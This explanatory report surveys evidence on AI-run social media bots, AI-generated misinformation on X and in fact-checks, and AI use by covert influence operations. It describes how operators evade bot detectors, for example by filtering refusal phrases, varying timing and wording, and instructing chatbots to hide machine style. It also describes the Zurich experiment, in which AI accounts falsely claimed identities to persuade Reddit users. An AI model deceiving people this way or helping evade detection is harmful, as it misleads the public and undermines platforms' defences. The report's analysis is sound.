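In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for 44 billion dollars. Twitter had told investors that fewer than 5 per cent of its "monetizable daily active users" were false or spam accounts. Musk, who soon wanted to withdraw, said the true share was much higher, and his lawyers used Botometer, a bot-detection tool, to argue that a third of visible accounts were false or spam. The sale went through that October before any court had ruled on the number. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) cites the dispute as a recent example of public interest in bots, and describes bot research as full of "seemingly irreconcilable findings".

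Twitter and Musk's side were measuring different things. Twitter counted only accounts that someone had logged into that day through its website or an app that could show ads, which left out accounts that only posted automatically through its programming interface. "False or spam" also differs from "bot", because people run some spam accounts by hand and many bots are legitimate. Twitter's staff reviewed random samples of accounts and could use private information such as phone numbers and internet addresses, while Musk's side could score accounts only on public information.

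Suppose that 1,000 accounts post on a given day and that software runs 150 of them. Ninety of these bots use only the programming interface, so the company excludes them and counts 910 users. Of the other 60 bots, 25 are honest services such as weather alerts and 35 are deceptive. Five of the 850 accounts run by people are also spam. The company can then correctly report that 40 of its 910 users, or 4.4 per cent, are false or spam, while a critic can correctly report that 15 per cent of posting accounts are bots.

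### Traces of AI accounts

The best-known network of AI bots was discovered because its operator carelessly let the bots post whatever ChatGPT returned, including refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

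Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which were made to look like news outlets. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and called the network fox8, after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies and had 74 followers on average.

Yang and Menczer had both worked on Botometer, which scored nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. Detectors of AI text did little better. GPTZero gave even the refusals scores near zero. With OpenAI's detector, Yang and Menczer found a cut-off that separated fox8 fairly well from an equal number of human accounts, but it also flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. They checked by hand the 250 with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Tweets as short as "thank you" or "amen" could get high scores.

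An operator can evade the search by filtering out posts that contain the phrase, or by using a model that doesn't refuse. The method is also more likely to find bots told to write harmful or hateful content. Refusals to write such content made up 81 per cent of the 1,205 tweets that exposed fox8, and a bot told to make friendly small talk would trigger few refusals of that kind. The 1,140 accounts are one badly run network, and their number can't be scaled up to the whole platform.

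Profile pictures allow a proper estimate of prevalence, but only of accounts with faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image model. GANs put the eyes in almost exactly the same place in every face they produce. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, measured how far the eyes were from that place in the profile pictures of 254,275 active Twitter accounts. They found 1,181 pictures close enough to be suspect and inspected them manually. Two of the researchers agreed that 113 were at least likely to be GAN faces, including 54 that were very likely, so more than nine in ten of the automatic flags were dropped.

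The result is that 0.021 to 0.044 per cent of accounts use a generated face, or roughly 8,500 to 17,900 accounts on an ordinary day. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found that 0.052 per cent were generated, so the order of magnitude is fairly secure for that kind of face at that time. It is only a lower bound for fake faces in general, because newer image models don't fix the position of the eyes. It also can't be read as a count of bots, because people run some of the accounts with generated faces, and a bot can use a stolen photograph instead, as fox8 did.

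There is still no reliable estimate of how many social media posts AI bots write. Most posts are too short for text detectors, and Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, soon after Yang and colleagues took their sample.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested more directly whether AI accounts can pass as ordinary users. They ran the test on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling the users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

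*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' short draft, covers 1,061 posts from November 2024 to March 2025, each randomly assigned to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system produced 16 drafts, a model chose one through a knock-out tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

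Personalised AI replies won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, 18 per cent of the time. Generic AI replies won them 17 per cent of the time, AI replies in the community's style 9 per cent, and human comments 3 per cent.

The comparison with humans is weak because people chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, whereas the three kinds of AI reply were randomly assigned and can be compared with each other. The researchers also dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent. This is lower than any of the three rates in the draft, perhaps because it includes comments that the analysis left out. Personalisation made no detectable difference. A delta is also easy to give in a forum whose members have asked to be contradicted.

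Some of the persuasion may also have come from lies about who was speaking. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, posted by 33 accounts and released by the forum's moderators with Reddit's permission. Of these comments, 43 per cent included a claim about the writer's identity and 65 per cent included an appeal to personal experience. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

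According to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. But nobody asked them, and some may have suspected it without saying so. The forum's strict civility rules may also have discouraged accusations. Still, the accounts lasted four months in a community that bans AI comments and whose members read arguments closely.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told members in late April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", because the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also said that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments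 that the university's ethics commission had approved to personalised ones, without consulting the commission again.

The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and saw no grounds for suppressing the results. Reddit then announced "formal legal demands", and the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologised and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The draft is therefore the only source for the persuasion rates.

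### Can people tell in a conversation?

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes tests in which judges had five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. They took GPT-4o, a baseline without such a persona, for the human 21 per cent of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple scripted program from the 1960s. An operator can change a chatbot's easily recognised default manner with a paragraph of instructions.

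Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found the opposite. They set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model, GPT-4, for a person. More time may have helped the judges, but it did not help in a newer test with a stronger model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people in Finland question ChatGPT 5.2 and a human in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

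The test had only 36 games, so it may have been too small to detect any skill the judges had. Judgements based on language, often on colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked about memories and feelings or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

People scrolling through a feed have a harder task than these judges in one respect, because nobody has told them that a machine is present and they rarely ask it anything. But an account also leaves a record of months of posts and contacts, which offers another way to find bots.

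### From single accounts to coordination

If a single account gives nothing away, researchers can look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. They first choose a kind of trace, such as the links each account shares, the posts it reposts or the times at which it is active. Then they calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. A common measure for links is

similarity = links shared by both / √(links shared by A × links shared by B).

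If two accounts have each shared 20 different links and have 16 in common, their similarity is 0.8. Two ordinary readers of the same newspaper might have one link in common, which gives 0.05. Researchers often give rare links more weight, because many unconnected people share popular ones. They then connect every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and look for dense clusters.

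Fox8 stands out on measures of this kind. The contacts between its accounts provide an independent test, unlike their shared links, which Yang and Menczer used to find the network. Each account followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas in real communities a few people have many followers and most have few. Fox8 accounts were also about twelve times as likely to reply to one another as were the other accounts that had posted the same ChatGPT phrase.

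These methods make mistakes too, because fans of a pop group or campaigners who all repost the same appeal can look like a botnet. Researchers define similarity in different ways and set the threshold by judgement. Yang and Menczer note that a method that works on one network often does badly on another.

Operators used to paste the same text into many accounts, and a program could find the copies. A language model can word every post differently, which removes one of the easiest clues. The operator can also vary the timing, avoid posting the same links and keep the accounts from following each other. The Zurich accounts show that few clues may remain. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive has 1,532 comments spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever appeared in the same discussion. They posted after random delays and argued against whatever each poster believed, so they had no common message.

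A political operation can't vary its accounts' posts quite so much, because they have to promote a candidate, a claim or a website. Software can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording and pick out accounts that keep making the same point. But a candidate's real supporters also make the same points, so the better the bots imitate them, the more real people a detector will flag along with the bots.

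There is little public evidence on how well methods for detecting coordinated accounts work against AI bots built to evade them. Without free access to Twitter's data, outsiders would struggle to repeat even the fox8 study. The platforms can also compare internet addresses, devices and sign-up records, which don't depend on what the accounts write. This may let them catch networks that look like unconnected people to outsiders, who can't check how many the platforms miss.

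## How much misinformation is made with AI?

About one in six of the misleading images that X users flagged between 2021 and early 2026 was AI-generated, as was about one in eight of the misleading videos. Most of the rest were real pictures and recordings with false captions. These are among the best figures available, but they cover only posts that somebody noticed and corrected. A random sample of everything false online would require checking an enormous number of ordinary posts by hand, and nobody has done that. Researchers instead start from items that other people have already judged misleading, so their results depend on who those people are and what they notice.

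Most of these items come from professional fact-checkers or from Community Notes, X's system for users to write and rate corrections to posts. X shows a note under a post only when enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and roughly one note in nine is shown.

### Images and videos on X

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) started with the 1.8 million notes in which X users called a post misleading between January 2021 and January 2026. They included notes that X never displayed, so some of the posts may be accurate. They kept notes containing words such as "photo" or "footage" and downloaded the posts, except deleted posts and those from suspended accounts. This left 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos, about 152,000 in all. A post can have several notes, so the number of distinct posts is lower.

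The researchers sorted the pairs into three categories: miscaptioned (authentic media in a misleading context), edited, and AI-generated. They first labeled each pair by searching its note for phrases such as "reused photo" or "AI-generated". Then Gemma 3, a Google model that can read text and images, labeled the pair using the post, its picture or video, and the note. When the two labels disagreed, the researchers ran Gemma again and took the majority of the three labels. The third label was not independent of the keyword search, because the prompt included the search result.

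Of the images, 60.2 per cent were miscaptioned, 23.3 per cent edited and 16.3 per cent AI-generated. Of the videos, 75.6 per cent were miscaptioned, 9.3 per cent edited and 12.8 per cent AI-generated. AI posts received slightly fewer notes each, so counting posts instead of pairs would probably raise the AI shares by one or two percentage points.

Chrysidis and his co-authors checked the labels on 600 pairs by hand. They agreed with 91 per cent of the AI labels on images and 87 per cent of those on videos, and with 88 to 95 per cent of the other labels. Miscaptioned pairs are so numerous that even a small error rate among them could mean a lot of AI content was missed. The true AI share of the images would be about 15 per cent if none of the wrongly labelled pairs in the other two categories were AI-generated, and about 21 per cent if all of them were. The same calculation for videos gives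 11 to 19 per cent.

The shares are also averages over a period in which AI pictures went from rare to common. The collection has 1,524 AI images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, so the share in late 2025 was probably above the average. AI videos increased especially fast towards the end. Chrysidis and colleagues point out that several jumps followed the release of new tools. Flagged AI images increased when OpenAI added its GPT-4o image generator to the free version of ChatGPT in April 2025, and flagged AI videos increased after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. It's plausible that the tools caused the jumps, but the evidence is only that the dates match, and companies released new models so often in these years that some increases would have followed a release by chance.

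False captions probably remain dominant because they are easy to write. Someone who wants a picture of a riot can put a new caption on a real one from another year or country, which needs no software.

### A stricter count

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) used only notes that raters had found helpful, which makes it more likely that the flagged posts were misleading. Of 82,076 posts flagged between January 2023 and January 2025, 6,024 (7.3 per cent) were AI-generated. This is about half the share that Chrysidis and his co-authors found on the same platform.

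Part of the gap arises because Drolsbach and her co-authors included posts without images or videos, and notes are rarely about AI text. Their breakdown by type of media implies that AI-generated content accounted for about 9 per cent of flagged posts with images, 9 per cent of those with videos and 3 per cent of those with neither.

Their data also end in January 2025, while about half of the AI images in the larger collection date from 2025. They counted every flagged post with a picture, even if the false part was in the text. The larger collection includes only posts whose notes mention the picture or video, so a higher proportion of them are fakes.

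The two teams also identified AI content differently. Drolsbach and her co-authors had Gemma 3 read the notes without the posts and record whether each note referred to AI-generated content. This method can miss AI pictures, because a note may debunk one by linking to a real photograph of the scene without mentioning AI. In the data of Chrysidis and colleagues, only 61 per cent of the notes on AI images and 53 per cent of those on AI videos mentioned AI or a particular AI tool. The 7.3 per cent figure is therefore probably too low, even for the posts it covers.

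Restricting the sample to helpful notes raises the measured share of AI videos, because raters agree more readily about AI. Raters reached agreement on at least one note for 36 per cent of flagged AI videos, compared with about 30 per cent of other flagged videos. This increase is too small to make up for the missed cases.

### What the AI posts are like

AI-generated misinformation is more often entertainment, and less often about politics or health, than other misinformation. Drolsbach and colleagues classed 19 per cent of the AI posts as entertainment, against 10 per cent of the others. Politics was still the largest topic among AI posts, at 39 per cent, but made up 47 per cent of the others. Health accounted for 4 per cent of AI posts and 11 per cent of the others.

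Gemma also rated the AI posts as less believable. About 77 per cent of them got the lowest of three believability ratings, against 62 per cent of other misleading posts. Only about 6 per cent in either group got the highest. But the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading. When they showed three people pairs of posts that Gemma had rated at opposite ends of the scale, the people mostly agreed about which was more believable. That supports the ranking, but nobody asked the users who saw the posts whether they had believed them.

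Misleading AI posts came from accounts with an average of about 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for other misleading posts. The accounts were also younger, at 6.9 years compared with 8.3. The authors conclude that smaller accounts are disproportionately responsible for AI misinformation, but these accounts are small only relative to those behind other misleading posts. Their average following is still very large, though a few celebrities may account for much of it.

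### Do AI fakes spread further?

Chrysidis and his co-authors called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies added up to more than those of 99 per cent of the flagged posts of the same type that month. For each category they then calculated

virality ratio = share of viral posts / share of all flagged posts.

A ratio of 1 means the category is as common among viral posts as among flagged posts in general. The average ratio over all months was 1.56 for AI images and 1.25 for AI videos. For miscaptioned posts, it was 0.91 for images and 0.97 for videos. For edited posts, it was 1.02 for images and 1.13 for videos.

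By definition, 1 per cent of flagged posts go viral, so a ratio of 1.56 means that a flagged AI image has about a 1.6 per cent chance of going viral. The difference is small in absolute numbers. The collection has roughly 2,000 image pairs a month, so about 20 of them count as viral. At a ratio of 1.56, about five of those 20 would be AI-generated, compared with about three if AI images spread like the rest. Because these counts are so small, the ratio varies a lot from month to month, but it was above 1 in most months, which makes pure chance an unlikely explanation.

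Drolsbach and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with another method. On average, the AI posts in their sample got 40 per cent more views, 48 per cent more likes and 17 per cent more reposts than the others. They then used a regression to control for topic, tone, type of media, number of followers and several other features. The model predicts the logarithm of the expected number of reposts, so its coefficient of 0.148 for AI posts means they got about 16 per cent more reposts than otherwise similar posts (*e*^0.148 ≈ 1.16). They also got 19 per cent more likes and 12 per cent more views.

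In the larger collection, AI posts drew more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts did. People seem to enjoy AI posts more than they argue about them, which fits with their larger share of entertainment.

Both comparisons may be skewed because they include only flagged posts. An AI picture that 200 people saw and nobody minded probably never got a note. The posts studied by Drolsbach and her co-authors averaged about two million views each, so nearly all posts with few views are missing. Their absence would skew the ratio if obscure AI posts were less likely to be flagged than obscure miscaptioned ones. They may be, since AI images typically waited 11.7 hours for their first note, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones. The AI pictures left in the sample would then be the ones that spread, and the ratio could exceed 1 even if AI pictures spread no further than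 other misleading pictures. Nobody has measured how much of the difference this explains.

### What fact-checkers find

Fact-checks rarely involved AI before 2023. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey led by Google researchers, used 83 trained raters to classify the claims in 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. About 80 per cent of recent claims relied on a picture, video or recording. Among the pictures, false context was the most common tactic throughout, and altered or fabricated images were the least common of the three main types. AI images were a tiny share of the altered or fabricated ones until the spring of 2023, but by the end of the year they were nearly as common in that group as ordinary photo edits.

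Some of that growth came from fact-checkers' interest in AI images. Dufour and his co-authors calculated a "hype index", the average number of fact-checks per image. For AI images, it rose sharply in early 2023, when a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket was circulating and many organisations debunked the same few pictures. It soon fell back to the level for other altered images. The survey removed duplicates before calculating most of its shares, but a simple count of fact-checks includes them.

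The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) publishes simple counts of this kind every month. In October 2025, 210 of 1,722 fact-checks by its members, or 12 per cent, concerned AI-generated content, which EDMO (2025) called a record. In November the share rose to 14 per cent, which EDMO (2025) again called a record. The number of fact-checks about AI had fallen to 205, but the share rose because members published fewer fact-checks on everything else. The share reached 16 per cent in December, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026).

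By May 2026 the share had fallen to about 11 per cent. It rose back to 15 per cent in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), probably because AI videos of football fans were in fashion. European fact-checkers published 210 fact-checks about AI that month, the same number as in October 2025, though fewer fact-checkers may have contributed to the June count.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that in Britain, claims confirmed or suspected to involve AI rose from 8 to 24 per cent of Full Fact's output within a year. Fact-checkers were certain or almost certain that AI was involved in 46 of the 112 cases in their collection. If the same proportion holds for the 24 per cent, the share with firm evidence is about 10 per cent.

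### Text and private messages

There is much less evidence on text. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran two detectors on a multilingual collection of social media posts whose claims professional fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as machine-written if one detector gave it the highest possible score for machine authorship and the other scored it above the minimum. The share was 0.93 per cent for posts from 2021, 1.85 per cent for 2023 and 2.15 per cent for the first three months of 2024.

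Those shares are about as small as the detectors' error rates. On five test collections, the combined method wrongly flagged between 0.25 and 5.8 per cent of human texts. Macko and his co-authors were "highly confident" that at least 1.7 per cent of the 2023 posts were AI-generated, because at least 93 per cent of the flags in their tests were correct. That inference doesn't hold, because around half or more of the test texts were machine-written, and flags are much more often correct when AI text is common. On the test collection of social media posts, the false-alarm rate was about 1 per cent, and at that rate more than half of the flags for 2023 would be wrong.

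A better estimate uses the 2021 share as the false-alarm rate, since very few people were posting with language models that year. Correcting for detector error also requires the sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that the detector catches, which ranged from 50 to 99 per cent in the tests. These inputs put the true share between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent in 2023 and between 1.3 and 2.5 per cent in early 2024. By Graphite's count, over a third of new English web articles were AI-generated by then, but people who posted false claims on social media were apparently still writing most of them themselves or copying them from others.

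AI text was slightly more common among false items than among true ones. In a set of news articles about American elections, the method flagged 3.3 per cent of the fake articles and 2.6 per cent of the real ones. Among the fact-checked posts, it flagged 1.4 per cent of those rated false and 0.8 per cent of those rated true, though the latter is only about six of 786 posts. Differences this small could be due to detector error. All these figures are old, and the current share could be several times higher.

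AI use is even harder to measure in private messages, because fact-checkers and note writers see them only when someone passes them on. In an early study from India, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected WhatsApp messages from volunteers. They reported in 2024 that about 1 per cent of the most widely forwarded messages contained AI-generated content. They counted true messages as well as false ones, so their figure can't be compared with the others. The study was also done before AI video became realistic.

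| Source | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Images that notes on X called misleading, 2021 to early 2026 | 16% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Videos that notes on X called misleading, same period | 13% |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | All posts on X with a helpful note, 2023 to early 2025 | 7% |
| EDMO | European fact-checks, June 2026 | 15% |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | Full Fact's fact-checks, 2025 to early 2026, including suspected AI | 24% |
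| Macko and colleagues | Text of fact-checked posts, early 2024, before correction | 2% |

### Image detectors are losing ground

Image detectors aren't accurate enough for researchers to run them on a random sample of pictures, as they do with web pages. A random sample would avoid depending on what users and fact-checkers notice. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on 10,866 AI images from their collection and an equal number of real, miscaptioned ones from the same years. Three were specialised detectors and three were general models that can interpret images (Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini). The specialised detectors were right 58 to 62 per cent of the time and the general models 66 to 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

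The systems caught a smaller share of newer AI images. RINE, one of the specialised detectors, caught 75 per cent of those from early 2023 but only 39 per cent of those from late 2025. Gemma 3's detection rate fell from 82 to 62 per cent. False alarms, in which a real photograph is labelled as AI-generated, stayed roughly constant.

Nobody retrained the detectors for the test, and one updated with recent images would presumably do better for a while. The general models' training data may also have included some of the older pictures, which would exaggerate the models' decline. About 9 per cent of the AI labels are wrong, so even a perfect detector would have scored well below 100. But wrong labels can't explain the decline unless they became much more common over time.

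Error rates this high make it impossible to correct a count reliably. The correction divides by the detector's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which for RINE in late 2025 was about 39% minus 31%, or 8 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate were off by one percentage point, the estimated share of AI images would shift by about ten points.

The detectors' weakness also affects the notes. Contributors increasingly cite chatbots as evidence that a picture is fake, most often Grok, which is built into X. In the test, Grok correctly identified 52 per cent of AI images and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of real ones. If 16 per cent of the pictures people asked it about were AI-generated, about two thirds of those it flagged would be real.

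### Which way the biases push

Nobody can count AI images directly, so the share of AI images in flagged and fact-checked material has to be judged by how those items were selected. Several biases affect that share, and some raise it while others lower it.

Notes cover only the misinformation that users notice. A convincing AI picture may pass as an ordinary photograph, which would make the measured AI share too low. A convincing false caption can escape too, but anyone who finds the original photograph can expose it, whereas an AI-generated picture has no original to find. The longer wait for a first note also suggests that AI pictures are somewhat harder to catch. On the other hand, most flagged AI posts are hard to believe, and users may flag a ridiculous AI picture when they would have ignored a dull old photograph, which would make the share too high. The measured share is probably too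 low overall, and increasingly so as the tools improve.

Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and their choices are more likely to make the AI share too high than too low. Full Fact's criteria include a claim's educational value as an example of a technique, which favours new techniques. Fact-checkers also favour claims that are spreading widely, so AI posts will be over-represented among fact-checks if they spread further than others.

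Both studies of X miss deleted posts that the researchers could no longer retrieve. Dufour and colleagues suspect that the most harmful items disappear first. If X suspends AI-run accounts in bulk, their posts disappear too, which makes the measured AI share too low. But people also delete miscaptioned posts when a note embarrasses them, and nobody knows which happens more often. The effect on the trend is clearer, because posts from 2023 had much longer to disappear than posts from 2025. Some of the measured growth in the number of AI images may therefore be an artefact of deletion.

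Counting every suspected case of AI use, as Full Fact's figure does, makes the share too high, while counting only cases where a note mentions AI makes it too low. Fact-checkers most often recognised AI by visible glitches, which they found in 68 of Full Fact's 112 cases, but such glitches are becoming rarer. Invisible watermarks partly make up for this, and Google's detection software found one in 13 of the cases. However, people who want to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't add watermarks.

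All of this evidence is consistent with between a tenth and a quarter of the images and videos that circulated as misinformation in 2025 being made with AI. The lower half of that range is hard to reconcile with the steep rise in flagged AI posts that year, unless note writers were paying much more attention to AI than before.

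## What have covert influence operations gained from AI?

AI has helped covert influence operations work faster and write more fluently in foreign languages, but there is little sign that it has brought them larger audiences. The operations with the widest reach achieved it by getting their stories into real news outlets. The operation with the highest impact rating so far used a chatbot mainly to write reports to a superior.

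Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe users they have banned. These companies can read what the operators typed into their models, including drafts and instructions from managers, and can search the web for the models' output. When they find a match, they don't need a detector to know that a model wrote it.

### From comments to office work

OpenAI's early report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered two operations from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The operations mostly used AI to generate text such as posts and comments, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Israeli operation also invented names and biographies for its fake accounts. All five mixed AI text with material from other sources. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI,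 told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main difficulty of getting the material in front of people in a credible way.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its members, some of them in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, used ChatGPT to translate articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish and to write routine local news for Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian outlets. They also generated comments to post under their own articles. Other generated comments complained about *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of Rudnev, and the members posted these under the magazine's posts about music. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

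A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated commentary on African politics, much of which appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database. His photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The user told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid the dashes that chatbots favour. Somebody had deleted the dashes from one article on a Ghanaian website, which left the sentences garbled.

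Operators also use AI to make pictures and videos, but much of what they ask for is clerical. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users behind a campaign about American data centres asked ChatGPT to write code for logging in to several platforms automatically, extract usernames and format worksheets. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT translate a list of services for clients and edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The network's most ambitious African project had an annual budget of up to 600,000 dollars.

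Some operators also let the model decide how their fake accounts respond to posts. In *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic described a commercial service that ran about 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients. The service used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write replies and to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

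### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of users, very probably in Russia, who had been promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel, with a street address and an index that scored countries on their "sovereignty". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the users gave ChatGPT instructions in Russian and asked for posts, mostly in English, that hid any sign of the writer's native language. The posts appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn.

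OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. A paper on migration by three researchers was credited to an Australian professor of food science. Another article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the author probably machine-translated a Russian text.

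Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were on the institute's list of experts. Fortune (2026) contacted another person on the list, who did not know the site was using her name, and noticed that two others had died before the institute was founded. The list also included at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

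Typical posts about the institute got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen such channels.

### Seven invented reporters

An Iranian operation used AI to prepare articles that it placed under the names of seven reporters who did not exist, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian. They had it check and revise their articles and write pitches to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

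That is six or seven articles a month, or about one for each invented reporter. A single freelance writer could manage this, so the operation didn't need AI for volume. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

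One of the invented reporters posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and publish a post without staff reviewing it first. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the reporters and has since removed their author pages.

It isn't clear how much the operation depended on ChatGPT. OpenAI had closed all the operation's accounts by August 2026, but the latest article appeared in October. Either the outlets were still publishing older material, or the operators had found another way to produce articles.

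The same operators generated batches of social media comments, including more than two dozen series of hostile replies to Iran International, a Persian-language television channel in Britain. Most of the comments got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports still looked impressive because they counted the views of the posts being commented on. A comment read by 40 people under a video with 500,000 views would be counted as having 500,000 views.

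### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale has six categories and measures how far an operation's material spreads from where the operators first posted it. A "breakout" happens when people outside the original community start sharing the material.

| Category | What it requires | OpenAI's examples |
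|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material stays in one community on one platform | – |
| 2 | It spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | Iranian comments |
| 3 | It spreads to several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end), Rybar (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside the platforms pick it up | Rudnev campaign and "Godsin" articles (both low end), Iranian articles |
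| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | None |

None of the five operations of May 2024 scored above 2. Ratings have risen since then, but this is weak evidence that operators have become better with AI, because the scale measures the kind of place an item reaches, not how many people see it there. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, yet it reached category 4 because a few regional news sites ran its articles. Rybar was rated lower, despite having 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify the content.

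A high rating also doesn't mean that AI was responsible. The Russian operation in category 5 ran a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mainly used ChatGPT to report on their work to an unknown superior.

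In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from the country. NPR attributed the high rating to this kind of public response from a political figure.

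The press coverage confirms the event and the politician's reaction, but the claim that a forged email led to the event comes from the operators. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for things they had nothing to do with. If the email did work, it could have worked just as well without a language model, because the deception was in the sender's address.

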